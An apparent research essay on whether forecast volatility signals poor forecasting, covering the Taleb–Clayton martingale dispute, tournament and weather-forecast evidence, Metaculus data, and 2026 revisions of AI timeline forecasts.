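People often judge a single stream of forecasts by its direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" towards views he had held years before. He suggested that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. If a forecast on Metaculus rises month after month, the site's users seem to have ignored an obvious trend.

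Lewis replies that only the average change has to be zero, and that rises and falls need not be equally likely. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of being re-elected as president of France. Someone who thinks Macron the favourite should expect the next piece of evidence to favour him too. If it does, she might go up to 63%, and if it doesn't, she might drop to 54%. Her forecast is sound if the rise has a 2/3 chance and the fall a 1/3 chance:

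(2/3 × 63%) + (1/3 × 54%) = 60%.

A politician's forecast chances will probably rise several times in a row as she avoids gaffes, even if the forecaster anticipated the evidence correctly. Likewise, the forecast for an event that could happen at any time before a deadline usually falls a little each month that it doesn't happen. A symmetric random walk is a special case, and Lewis thinks it is uncommon on forecasting platforms. The drift looks even worse in hindsight, once we know that the politician made no gaffe.

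Lewis also warns forecasters against taking credit when the crowd moves toward their view. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a rival gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. The crowd moves toward the rival's forecast nine times out of ten, but her average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090. Counting only how often she was "ahead" would make her look like the better forecaster.

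Lewis is right about the mathematics, but drift can still be weak evidence of sluggishness, because sluggish forecasters produce it more often than sound ones do. One reader of Lewis's argument guessed that the drift on Metaculus was twice as likely if its users were sluggish than if they weren't. If that guess is right, someone who started at even odds should now think there is a 67% chance that they were sluggish. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was making a narrower complaint, that people on Metaculus should have expected the recent advances in AI and so should not have changed their timelines so much when those advances came. Lewis's argument doesn't rebut that complaint, which depends on what was foreseeable at the time.

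Separating sluggishness from harmless drift requires including the streams that reversed and testing whether the average change was predictable. The Metaculus forecaster who admitted to being slow to revise ran this test on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using the median forecast that the site displays. If users were sluggish, a rise one day should tend to be followed by another the next.

He found instead that the median tended to fall after a rise. He suspected noise, since on a question with few forecasters one odd forecast can move the median until others correct it. Consistent with this, reversals were weaker on questions with more forecasts, and those with the most forecasts showed slight momentum. He put the correlation there at roughly 0.1 by eye, which means that after a rise of 1 point, one would expect a further rise of about a tenth of a point. He said he had to "torture the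 data" to find even this much, and he wasn't fully convinced it was real.

The result counts against exploitable day-to-day trends in Metaculus forecasts in general. It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's complaint, which concerned changes over years. If a crowd took three years to absorb a piece of news, its forecast would move only slightly each day, and daily noise could easily hide that movement.

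## The dispute over volatile election forecasts

The best-known dispute over whether a forecast moved too much concerns the 2016 American presidential election. FiveThirtyEight, a website run by Nate Silver, published a running estimate of Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump. The estimate ranged from 55% to 85% over the last five months of the campaign. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thought forecasts like this broke the rules of probability.

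Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, accused forecasters of two kinds of "stark errors". Some had given Trump a 0.1% to 3% chance of winning. Others had cut his chance from 48% to 15% while calling the race uncertain. Taleb argued that if the race was that uncertain, the forecasts should have stayed near 50% and hardly moved until late in the campaign.

### The forecast as the price of a bet

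Taleb treats a candidate's probability of winning as the price of a binary option, a bet that pays $1 if the candidate wins. If a forecaster will buy and sell at her own forecasts, and those forecasts rise and fall predictably, a trader can buy the bet from her when they are low and sell it back when they are high. Her forecasts must therefore form a martingale. To calculate what they should be, Taleb models the candidate's expected vote share as drifting at random until election day.

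His own formula is complicated because it keeps the vote share between 0% and 100%. Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, a reply to Taleb, uses a simpler model without those limits. If the drift has no trend, it gives

probability of winning = Φ(lead / remaining drift).

The lead is the candidate's current vote share minus the share needed to win. The remaining drift is the standard deviation of the change still to come, and it is proportional to the square root of the time left. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is lower than the value *x* standard deviations above its mean.

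Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points. If the remaining drift is also 2 points, the probability of winning is Φ(1), or 84%. If the remaining drift is 6 points, it is Φ(1/3), or 63%. If the lead then shrinks to 1 point, the first forecast drops by 15 percentage points to 69%, and the second drops by 6 percentage points to 57%. For a given lead, a forecaster who expects more drift should be closer to 50% and should react less to each poll.

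Small changes in the polls can still move a sound forecast considerably. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) give an example from that year's race in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. They assumed that Joe Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to win. If his expected share was 54%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, his chance of winning was 87.5%. Lowering his expected share by half a point, a change too small for anyone to measure, reduced his chance to 81.6%.

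### Why more drift does not make a steadier forecast

Clayton accepts that, for a given lead, more remaining drift brings the forecast closer to 50%, but he denies that more drift makes the forecast steadier over a whole campaign. If opinion drifts a lot, it will already have done so by the time the forecaster looks, so the leads she sees will tend to be larger, and the two effects cancel out.

The cancellation is exact halfway through a campaign that began level. The drift so far and the drift to come then have the same standard deviation, *s*. The lead is *s* times a standard normal variable *Z*, so dividing it by the standard deviation of the remaining drift gives *Z*. The forecast is therefore Φ(*Z*), which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, whatever the size of *s*. It has only a 20% chance of lying between 40% and 60%. Its expected movement by that date is 1/12, a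 third of the 0.25 expected over the whole campaign.

In Taleb's numerical example, as Clayton describes it, the forecast stays close to 50% until just before election day and then jumps to nearly 100%. That jump alone has a movement of about 0.25, so the earlier steadiness only postponed the movement. If opinion drifts as in the model, a forecaster would produce this path only by continually expecting more drift than the polls had shown. Clayton objects that Taleb neither states nor defends this assumption.

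The same model can show how much a wrong assumption worsens a forecast. Three forecasters start at 50% and revise once, halfway through the campaign. The second column shows the forecast each would give if the lead equalled one standard deviation of the true remaining drift.

| Drift the forecaster expects | Forecast | Expected movement by halfway | Expected Brier score at halfway | Expected total movement |
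|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the true drift | 63% | 0.016 | 0.194 | 0.210 |
| The true drift | 84% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| A third of the true drift | 99.9% | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.372 |

Expecting too much drift harms accuracy as much as expecting too little, but it makes a forecaster look calm rather than erratic. Anyone who judged by steadiness alone would rank a forecaster who expects too much drift above one who expects the right amount.

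Clayton also rejects the charge that such forecasts allow arbitrage, which in finance strictly means a trade with some chance of profit and no chance of loss. If a forecaster revises by the rules of probability, her forecasts are a martingale under her own probabilities. Nobody can be certain of profiting from her unless she has assigned a positive probability to an impossible event or zero probability to a possible one. A trader with better information can expect to win money from her, but that shows only that his forecasts are better.

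This is a weak defence of a forecast, because a forecaster with a badly wrong model can meet the same condition. Clayton later gave the example of a gambler who bets on red three times at roulette and forecasts his chance of finishing ahead. If he thinks red comes up half the time, he starts at 50% and moves to 75% or 25% after the first spin. By his own figures, his forecast is a martingale. But red comes up only 47% of the time on an American wheel, so on average his forecast drifts down. Someone who bet against his forecast would probably make money.

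### A trade against a volatile forecaster

Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, answered that Taleb's paper never mentioned FiveThirtyEight. They objected to the site's abrupt changes over short periods, not to a move from 55% to 85% within five months. They also insisted that only future drift matters to the price of a bet. That is true of the price on any one day, but Clayton's argument was about how the price changes over the campaign.

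Their new argument was a trading strategy. At each moment the trader holds a number of $1 bets on the candidate equal to twice the starting forecast minus twice the current one. A negative number means betting against the candidate. By the end, the trader's profit in dollars is

movement − (final forecast − starting forecast)².

Suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, where it stays until the election. At 80%, the trader bets against the candidate by selling 0.6 of a unit that pays $1 if the candidate wins. He makes 18 cents when the forecast falls back to 50%, whoever wins. If the forecast had stayed at 80% until the election, he would have lost 12 cents if the candidate won and made 48 cents if the candidate lost. When 80% is the right probability, that loss and gain average out to zero.

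The strategy breaks even on average against a sound forecaster, because her expected movement equals the expected square of her total change. On average, it makes money from forecasters who keep reversing themselves and loses money to those who revise too slowly. The squared total change can't exceed 1, so the trader always profits if movement exceeds 1. But Clayton pointed out in 2020 that this is arbitrage only if the trader knows beforehand that movement will exceed 1.

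### Whether one campaign can show too much volatility

The argument resumed during the 2020 campaign, when Clayton and Madeka debated in the comments under *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts* (2020) by Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had helped to build *The Economist*'s election forecast. Clayton wrote that no one could tell whether FiveThirtyEight had allowed for too much or too little volatility. Madeka replied that tests of a single series exist, and cited Augenblick and Rabin. He also cited a test for fund managers, in which a manager's portfolio must have grown twenty times as much as the market to give 95% confidence that the manager can beat it.

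Clayton then posted a series of forecasts without giving its source and asked Madeka whether it was a martingale. Madeka declined to analyse it. Clayton revealed that he had generated it from Taleb's model and that its movement was about 0.89, far more than FiveThirtyEight's in 2016. He called the series typical, which is doubtful because a sound forecast's expected movement is never more than 0.25, so at most 28% of sound forecast series can reach 0.89. Still, the model that Taleb offered as the remedy had produced a series that looked much worse than FiveThirtyEight's.

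Other commenters objected that a list of numbers can't be a martingale by itself, because the term describes what a forecaster expects given her information. They were right, but some lists are very unlikely to come from a sound forecaster. One commenter imagined a light that may switch on or off each night for 30 nights, with forecasters estimating the chance that it will be on at the end. If the light starts on, a forecaster who thinks it has a 1% chance of switching each night will begin at 77%. The expected movement of her forecasts is 0.18, so the chance that their actual movement reaches 3.6 is at most 5%.

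If the true chance of a switch is 25% a night, her movement will average about 4.3, and an outsider can usually tell from this one series that something is wrong. A forecaster who knew the true chance would still be within a percentage point of 50% with six nights to go. Taleb's advice suits this case, because the state of the light tonight is almost no help in predicting its state in a month.

The 2016 swings were much smaller. A sound forecast at 85% has at most a 1 in 3 chance of falling to 55% before settlement. If the chance were higher, the average of the later forecasts would be below 85% even if the forecast rose to 100% in all other cases. By the same reasoning, a forecast at 80% has at most a 1 in 4 chance of falling to 20%, and at most a 1 in 16 chance of falling to 20% and then returning to 80%. A single drop from 85% to 55%, the full range Clayton reports for 2016, is therefore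 weak evidence of a fault, though repeated drops would be stronger evidence.

Madeka was right that a single series of forecasts can in principle move too much, but, as Clayton pointed out, nobody had shown that FiveThirtyEight's did. By the end of the exchange, Clayton thought much of the dispute came from the word "arbitrage", which he used to mean a guaranteed profit and Madeka used to mean an unusually good one.

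### How much anyone could know early

Research on polls provides a better case against the 2016 forecasts. Gelman and colleagues note that polls, unlike sound forecasts, can move predictably. In 1988 early polls put Michael Dukakis well ahead of George H. W. Bush, but a well-informed forecaster should already have allowed for the expected shift towards Bush. Gelman and colleagues also attribute apparent swings in 2012 and 2016 partly to changes in which candidate's supporters were willing to answer pollsters. A forecaster who took those swings for real changes of opinion would have revised the forecast too much.

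Gelman and colleagues say that FiveThirtyEight's method was not Bayesian, so Clayton's result that a consistent forecaster produces a martingale did not apply to it. *The Economist*'s forecast was not fully Bayesian either. It used current economic and political conditions without allowing for how they might change by November, and Gelman and colleagues think this made it too confident in the early months that Biden would win. The forecast was nonetheless steady, giving Biden an 84% chance in June 2020 and 87% on 1 September, and he won.

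A steady forecast did much worse in 2016. That August, the neuroscientist Sam Wang explained in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?* that he averaged the whole year's polls and assumed the result would be close to that average. He compared relying on the latest polls to forecasting next week's temperature from a single reading. The main difficulty was deciding how far the result might be from the average. The figure had been as high as 6 points before 2004 and below 3 since then. Wang began with 6 but expected to switch to a figure based on that year's calmer polls, which would make his forecast more certain.

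According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016), Wang's final forecast gave Clinton an over 99% chance of winning, while Silver's was in the low 70s. When Trump won, Wang's Brier score was at least 0.98 and Silver's was about 0.5. Wang later wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium site that their estimates of Clinton's lead had been very similar. He had assumed that the error shared by polls across the states would be less than 1 point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty was equivalent to about 4 points. For example, a 3-point lead gives a 99.9% chance of winning if the error is 1 point, and a 77% chance if it is 4 points.

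One election isn't enough to rank two forecasters, but it does show that a forecast may be steady because the forecaster is overconfident or because they claim to know little. A volatile forecast can be sound if the news that moves it is relevant to the result. Choosing between a steady forecast and a volatile one requires knowing how much of the result can be known early, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

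### Questions without polls or a fixed date

Even for elections, Taleb's advice does not determine what the first forecast should be. Gelman (2023), in *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting*, imagines someone who knows very little a year before an election in which the Democrats need 52% of the vote. She could give them a 50% chance of winning, which implies that she expects them to get 52%. Or she could expect them to get 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, which gives them only a 37% chance. Both are attempts to express ignorance, and if she keeps her forecast steady, she is stuck with whichever she chose.

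Someone forecasting when AI will reach some ability has no poll to measure how close the event is. She also has no earlier arrivals of the same ability from which to estimate the drift, whereas Wang could look at how far the polls had moved in 16 earlier campaigns.

An election also has a date by which the uncertainty must end. A candidate who leads by 2 points with 100 days left and a remaining drift of 2 points has an 84% chance of winning. If the lead is the same with 25 days left, the remaining drift has halved and the chance is 98%. The arrival of a technology has no set date, and although a deadline in the question fixes when the forecast must settle, it doesn't make the technology's progress easier to predict as the deadline approaches.

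Greater uncertainty also does not always pull these forecasts towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology in 2045, with a standard deviation of 5 years. If her forecast follows a normal distribution, she gives the technology about a 2% chance of arriving by 2035. That chance rises to 16% if she becomes less sure of the date and doubles the standard deviation, but it falls below 2% if she instead begins to doubt that the technology is possible at all.

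## Whether movement has tracked accuracy in past forecasts

Testing whether forecasters whose forecasts move a lot tend to be less accurate takes many forecast streams with known outcomes, not just one election. Researchers now have such streams from a forecasting tournament, prediction websites, a betting exchange and weather centres. In the tournament, people who revised in small steps were clearly more accurate than people who revised in large ones. In weather forecasting, steadier forecasts have been little or no more accurate than jumpy ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from forecasts made hours, days or months ahead.

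### A tournament, a baseball model and a betting exchange

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three collections of forecasts in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), a draft of the article that introduced the test. The last column of the table shows total movement divided by the total fall in uncertainty, a ratio that should be about 1 for sound forecasters.

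| Forecasts | Events | Number of forecasts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical tournament, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball model, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair prices during matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The forecasts of the tournament's 3,408 volunteers moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and 64% of the volunteers had positive excess movement. Random reporting errors could produce the same result, but only if a forecaster who really believed 50% typically reported a number about 13 points away. Augenblick and Rabin thought errors that large were implausible.

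Excess movement also tended to persist in the same people. In the tournament, a forecaster's excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.23 with her excess movement in the second half. Among people who made more forecasts than average, whose habits are easier to measure, the correlation was 0.71. If the forecasters were sound, the expected correlation would be zero.

FanGraphs is a baseball website whose model estimates a team's chance of winning after every play, using the results of similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. When a home run tied a game in May 2008, for example, the San Diego Padres' chance rose from 27% to 60%. Over five seasons the model's forecasts moved 7% too little. One guess by Augenblick and Rabin is that baseball had changed, so that a lead that used to win 90% of games now won nearly all of them. They also note that a model that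 uses only the current score can break the equality while remaining well calibrated, because it leaves out how the game reached that score.

On Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other, prices moved 4.6% more than they should have, or 1.2% more when the smallest trades were excluded. Augenblick and Rabin took this as a hint that markets may reduce the excess movement in individuals' beliefs. But total movement can be close to the right amount because opposite errors offset each other. Augenblick and colleagues found that betting markets, like people in experiments, overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

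These ratios show whether forecasts moved too much relative to how much their uncertainty fell, but not whether the people whose forecasts moved most were the least accurate.

### Small steps and accurate forecasters

The best evidence on that question comes from the same tournament. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of its forecasters and 481 of its questions, from four seasons between 2011 and 2015. They randomly split each person's questions in half and compared how the person revised forecasts on one half with the person's accuracy on the other. They also scored people relative to others who had forecast the same question. A few questions with many surprising developments therefore could not create a link between revising and accuracy.

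The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, and revisions averaged 20 percentage points. People who made larger revisions on one half of their questions had worse Brier scores on the other half, with a correlation of 0.45, while people who forecast more often had better scores, with a correlation of −0.32. Revision size was also a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two halves, slightly higher than the 0.75 for accuracy.

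The next table divides the forecasters at the median step (19 points) and the median number of forecasts per question (1.6). The tournament's Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

| Typical revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
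| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The best group's score is 0.140 lower than the worst group's, and discrimination accounts for 0.119 of that difference. So the forecasters who made small, frequent updates were mainly better at telling which events would happen, and only a little better at choosing probabilities that matched what they knew.

These results are about the size of each revision, not total movement. The tournament's superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, or about four revisions, which averaged 11 points each and add up to a movement of about 0.05. The average forecaster's single revision of 20 points gives 0.04. By this rough estimate, which treats every revision as average in size, the superforecasters moved about as much as everyone else before settlement but spread the movement over more revisions.

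Small revisions and frequent revisions seem to help for different reasons. People who made small revisions were already more accurate than others on their first forecast. They did better on tests of reasoning but followed the news no more closely. By the last third of the time a question was open, the size of their revisions no longer predicted their accuracy. People who revised frequently started no better than others but had much better final forecasts. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links.

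A small revision is largely a sign that the first forecast was good. To test whether people would have done better by moving less, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller, and the Brier scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. If anything, forecasters had moved slightly too little, and advice to take smaller steps would have made them less accurate.

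The tournament's organisers also gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and revising in response to news. The trained group's revisions averaged 19 points, against 22 for the others, and its forecasts were more accurate. In Scientific American, the researchers cited this as evidence that people can learn to update better, though the training did not include advice to make small revisions. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions. It is doubtful that this figure measures a causal effect, because training that improves first forecasts would both make people more accurate and leave them less to correct.

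There is an apparent contradiction in these findings. The recalculation suggests that people moved too little, but Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement, averaging 0.074 per question for people who took large steps and only 0.006 for people who took small ones. A bad first forecast can explain both. Suppose someone says 10% for events that in fact happen 30% of the time. Her starting uncertainty is 0.09. If she never revises, her movement at settlement averages

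(0.3 × 0.9²) + (0.7 × 0.1²) = 0.25.

If she corrects herself to 30% after a week, her expected total is also 0.25 (0.2² + 0.21). Either way, she has an excess of 0.16 without overreacting.

The type of question may also explain part of the link. About three quarters of the tournament's questions asked whether an event would happen by a certain date, and the event did not happen. Someone who starts such a question at 5% and drifts down to zero gets an excellent score and can't take a large step on the way. On the remaining questions, the estimated effect of step size was only a third as large, and the true effect could easily be zero. The researchers expect their result to hold where change is more common, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. They also say it may not carry over to subjects where news comes in large pieces, such as clinical trials.

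Step size is most useful for judging forecasters who have no track record. When Atanasov and colleagues controlled for past accuracy, the estimated effect of step size fell by three quarters. They suggest using revision habits to identify good forecasters on questions that resolve far in the future, such as those about the emergence of disruptive technologies.

### Questions that moved more on Metaculus

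Metaculus forecasts that moved more appear at first sight to have been less accurate. In March 2023 an analyst downloaded the site's community forecasts and measured their movement over the second half of each question's life, because early forecasts tend to be less reliable. The table shows how three quantities correlated with the Brier score on settled yes-or-no questions. A positive correlation means that higher values went with worse forecasts.

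| Measure | All subjects (1,374 questions) | AI (33 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Excess movement | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Fall in uncertainty | −0.14 | −0.15 |

A perfectly sound forecaster can produce the same pattern, although one reader remarked that these figures, taken at face value, imply that updating on Metaculus is useless or even harmful. Dora did this when she moved from 30% to 60% on the 100 questions with the promising sign (a movement of 0.09) and from 30% to 15% on the other 200 (0.0225). Her new forecasts have average Brier scores of 0.24 on the first group and 0.1275 on the second, so she scored worse on the questions where she moved more.

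Across all 300 questions, the correlation between her movement and her score is 0.24, almost the same as on Metaculus. Her score also has a correlation of 0.24 with excess movement and −0.24 with the fall in uncertainty, so all three correlations have the same direction as on Metaculus. Revising her forecasts still improved her average score. The correlation between movement and score arises because the evidence that moved her furthest also left her close to 50%, where any forecaster's expected score is poor.

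Late surprises have a similar effect. If a forecast stays at 3% for months and then jumps on unexpected news, the jump adds movement and the earlier forecasts score terribly. At the time, one of the community's worst results was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default, which few people had foreseen. Several readers of the analysis thought more generally that people mostly revise because new facts emerge, and that questions with surprising new facts are harder to forecast.

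Comparing forecasts on different questions can mislead, even in a large sample. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, forecasts made more than five years ahead had an average Brier score of 0.140, better than the 0.162 for those made less than a year ahead. This is probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. To find out whether revising helps, one has to compare forecasters on the same question, as Atanasov and colleagues did, or a person's old and new forecasts.

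The Metaculus figures don't show that revising improves forecasts, either. One reader gave the example of someone who tries to work out whether the earth is flat by reading only flat-earth websites, and whose forecast gets worse the more they update. If most users of a site relied on similarly one-sided sources about a subject, their forecasts would also get less accurate the more they moved.

The AI figures are weaker still. If movement had no connection with accuracy, a correlation as strong as 0.28 would occur by chance in 11% of samples of 33 questions. The 0.36 correlation for excess movement would occur in 4%, which meets the usual standard of significance, but the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.63. Excess movement was also the only one of 17 measures the analyst compared with accuracy on the AI questions that met the standard, and about one in 17 would meet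 it by chance.

### Jumps in weather forecasts

Weather centres issue a new forecast for the same day every six to twelve hours, so they have a very large number of forecast streams with known outcomes. Meteorologists call large changes between successive forecasts "jumpiness". Most centres now run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The spread of an ensemble, or how far its forecasts disagree, shows how uncertain the forecast is.

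In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson studied forecasts of air pressure patterns over north-western Europe from 2007 to 2009. They grouped the summer forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) by how many jumps in a row the latest runs had made, from none to three. The forecast errors differed little between these groups. When they grouped the same forecasts by ensemble spread, the errors differed clearly.

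*Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about storms. It compared ensembles from ECMWF, the British Met Office and the American National Centers for Environmental Prediction over three hurricane seasons. Five days ahead, ECMWF's average forecast of a storm's position was off by about 175 km to one side or the other, and it typically shifted by about 80 km in the next run, twelve hours later.

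Hurricane Laura was one of the jumpiest of the study's 139 cases. Between 22 and 24 August 2020, ECMWF's runs alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the likeliest landfall, while the Met Office's forecasts stayed fairly steady. The storm reached Louisiana on 27 August, and its actual position was within the range of all but one of ECMWF's jumpy ensembles. Across all the cases, different centres almost never had severe flip-flops at the same time. Richardson and colleagues infer that the jumps came mostly from model faults or too few ensemble members, and much less from the weather itself.

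The researchers used two measures of jumpiness for a whole sequence of runs. One is the average change from each run to the next. The other subtracts the overall change between the first and last runs to isolate reversals. The table shows how each measure correlated with the forecast error averaged over the sequence.

| Centre | Average change | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| Met Office | 0.56 | −0.01 |
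| National Centers for Environmental Prediction | 0.67 | −0.30 |

The first column resembles the Metaculus result and probably has a similar cause. A forecast that starts far from the storm's true path and gradually approaches it has both large changes and large early errors. Sequences with more back-and-forth did not have larger errors, and at two of the centres their errors were somewhat smaller. For single forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the size of the next change was a weak guide to error (correlations from −0.01 to 0.42), and spread was usually a much better one (0.27 to 0.67). Richardson and colleagues advise against treating agreement between successive runs as a reason for confidence.

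Not all the evidence agrees. In temperature forecasts for 27 places in the north-eastern United States in early 2007, consistency from run to run and ensemble spread were the two best predictors of error in the daily high for up to nine days ahead. Consistency may therefore be informative for at least some kinds of weather.

A forecast can also be consistent but wrong. *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2024) describes a measure of jumpiness that counts how often successive forecasts switch from one side of a storm's actual path to the other. A model that always puts storms too far east will look consistent by this measure, even if its forecasts shift by hundreds of kilometres. But jumps can be expensive even when they don't indicate how accurate the forecasts are. Richardson cites a simulation by McLay in which a person who had to act on the forecasts had the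 highest expenses when the forecasts were jumpiest.

For a yes-or-no forecast, the equivalent of spread is *p*(1 − *p*). A sound forecaster's 60% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24, whether she has held it for a year or moved to it yesterday from 20%. The forecast's history can help predict her error only when her stated uncertainty is wrong. That may be why movement has been a better guide to accuracy for volunteers in a tournament than for weather models. Many of the volunteers were poorly calibrated, whereas ECMWF's spread roughly matches its average error.

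### How few of these forecasts were long-range

Half of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues used lasted 81 days or less, and no season of the tournament ran longer than about ten months. The baseball and Betfair forecasts ended with the game. The cyclone forecasts looked at most five days ahead. *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts* covers forecasts of European weather patterns up to two weeks ahead and finds the largest jumps at seven to nine days. At each of these horizons, forecasters soon receive useful news, but they may not on a question about 2050.

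The websites have longer questions, but few had settled when people analysed them. In 2023 Metaculus had only eight questions on which anyone could score a forecast made five years before settlement. PredictionBook had more, and 1,369 of the 47,548 predictions in one analysis of the site had horizons of more than five years. But its users rarely revised their predictions, and three people made half of the 9,230 updates. People who updated were no more accurate overall, though there were too few of them for this to show much. The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected ran for 25 years, but each person made each forecast only once.

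Nobody has yet tested whether people who revise their forecasts in small steps on three-month questions also make better forecasts for 2040. The link between small steps and accuracy could be weaker for 2040, because it depended mostly on good first forecasts, and someone who knows the base rates for elections and treaties may have no comparable base rate for a new technology. The link could also hold, since step size predicted accuracy best early in a question's life, and the early part of a question about 2040 lasts many years. Results from Metaculus may eventually make a test possible, but the 199 AI questions on the site in March 2023 had an average settlement date of 2050.

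## What the revisions of AI timelines show

Few questions about advanced AI have been resolved, but many forecasters have revised their answers several times and explained why. Some have moved their dates by decades, while others have kept the same date for 25 years. Their records show how much of the movement came from new evidence and allow a first comparison between forecasters who changed their dates and those who didn't.

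### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace all of the company's human researchers as well. The table gives the median dates forecast by two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

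| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April update relied mainly on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the AI can complete with a given success rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues added results for three new models and switched to a revised version of the benchmark. Kokotajlo's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had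 impressed him.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. Measured as the speedup minus one, the gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so points to May 2028. The group was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but it also admitted that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

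The November update followed a METR report on Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the acceleration. It concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

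Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, since four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In their most aggressive model forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4%. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

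The last row of the table understates this revision because its milestone is harder. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, so his median for that milestone moved at least a year closer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists others who revised their timelines after the METR report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also notes that many people were sceptical. Revisions prompted by the same report are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

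### Forecasters who moved less

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects advanced AI much later. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

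The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their overall median, which allows for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, is later, in the late 2050s.

The panel had not forecast AGI dates before, so its dates can't be compared with earlier ones. On the repeated question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the average answer rose over nine months by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 (the level of electricity) the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

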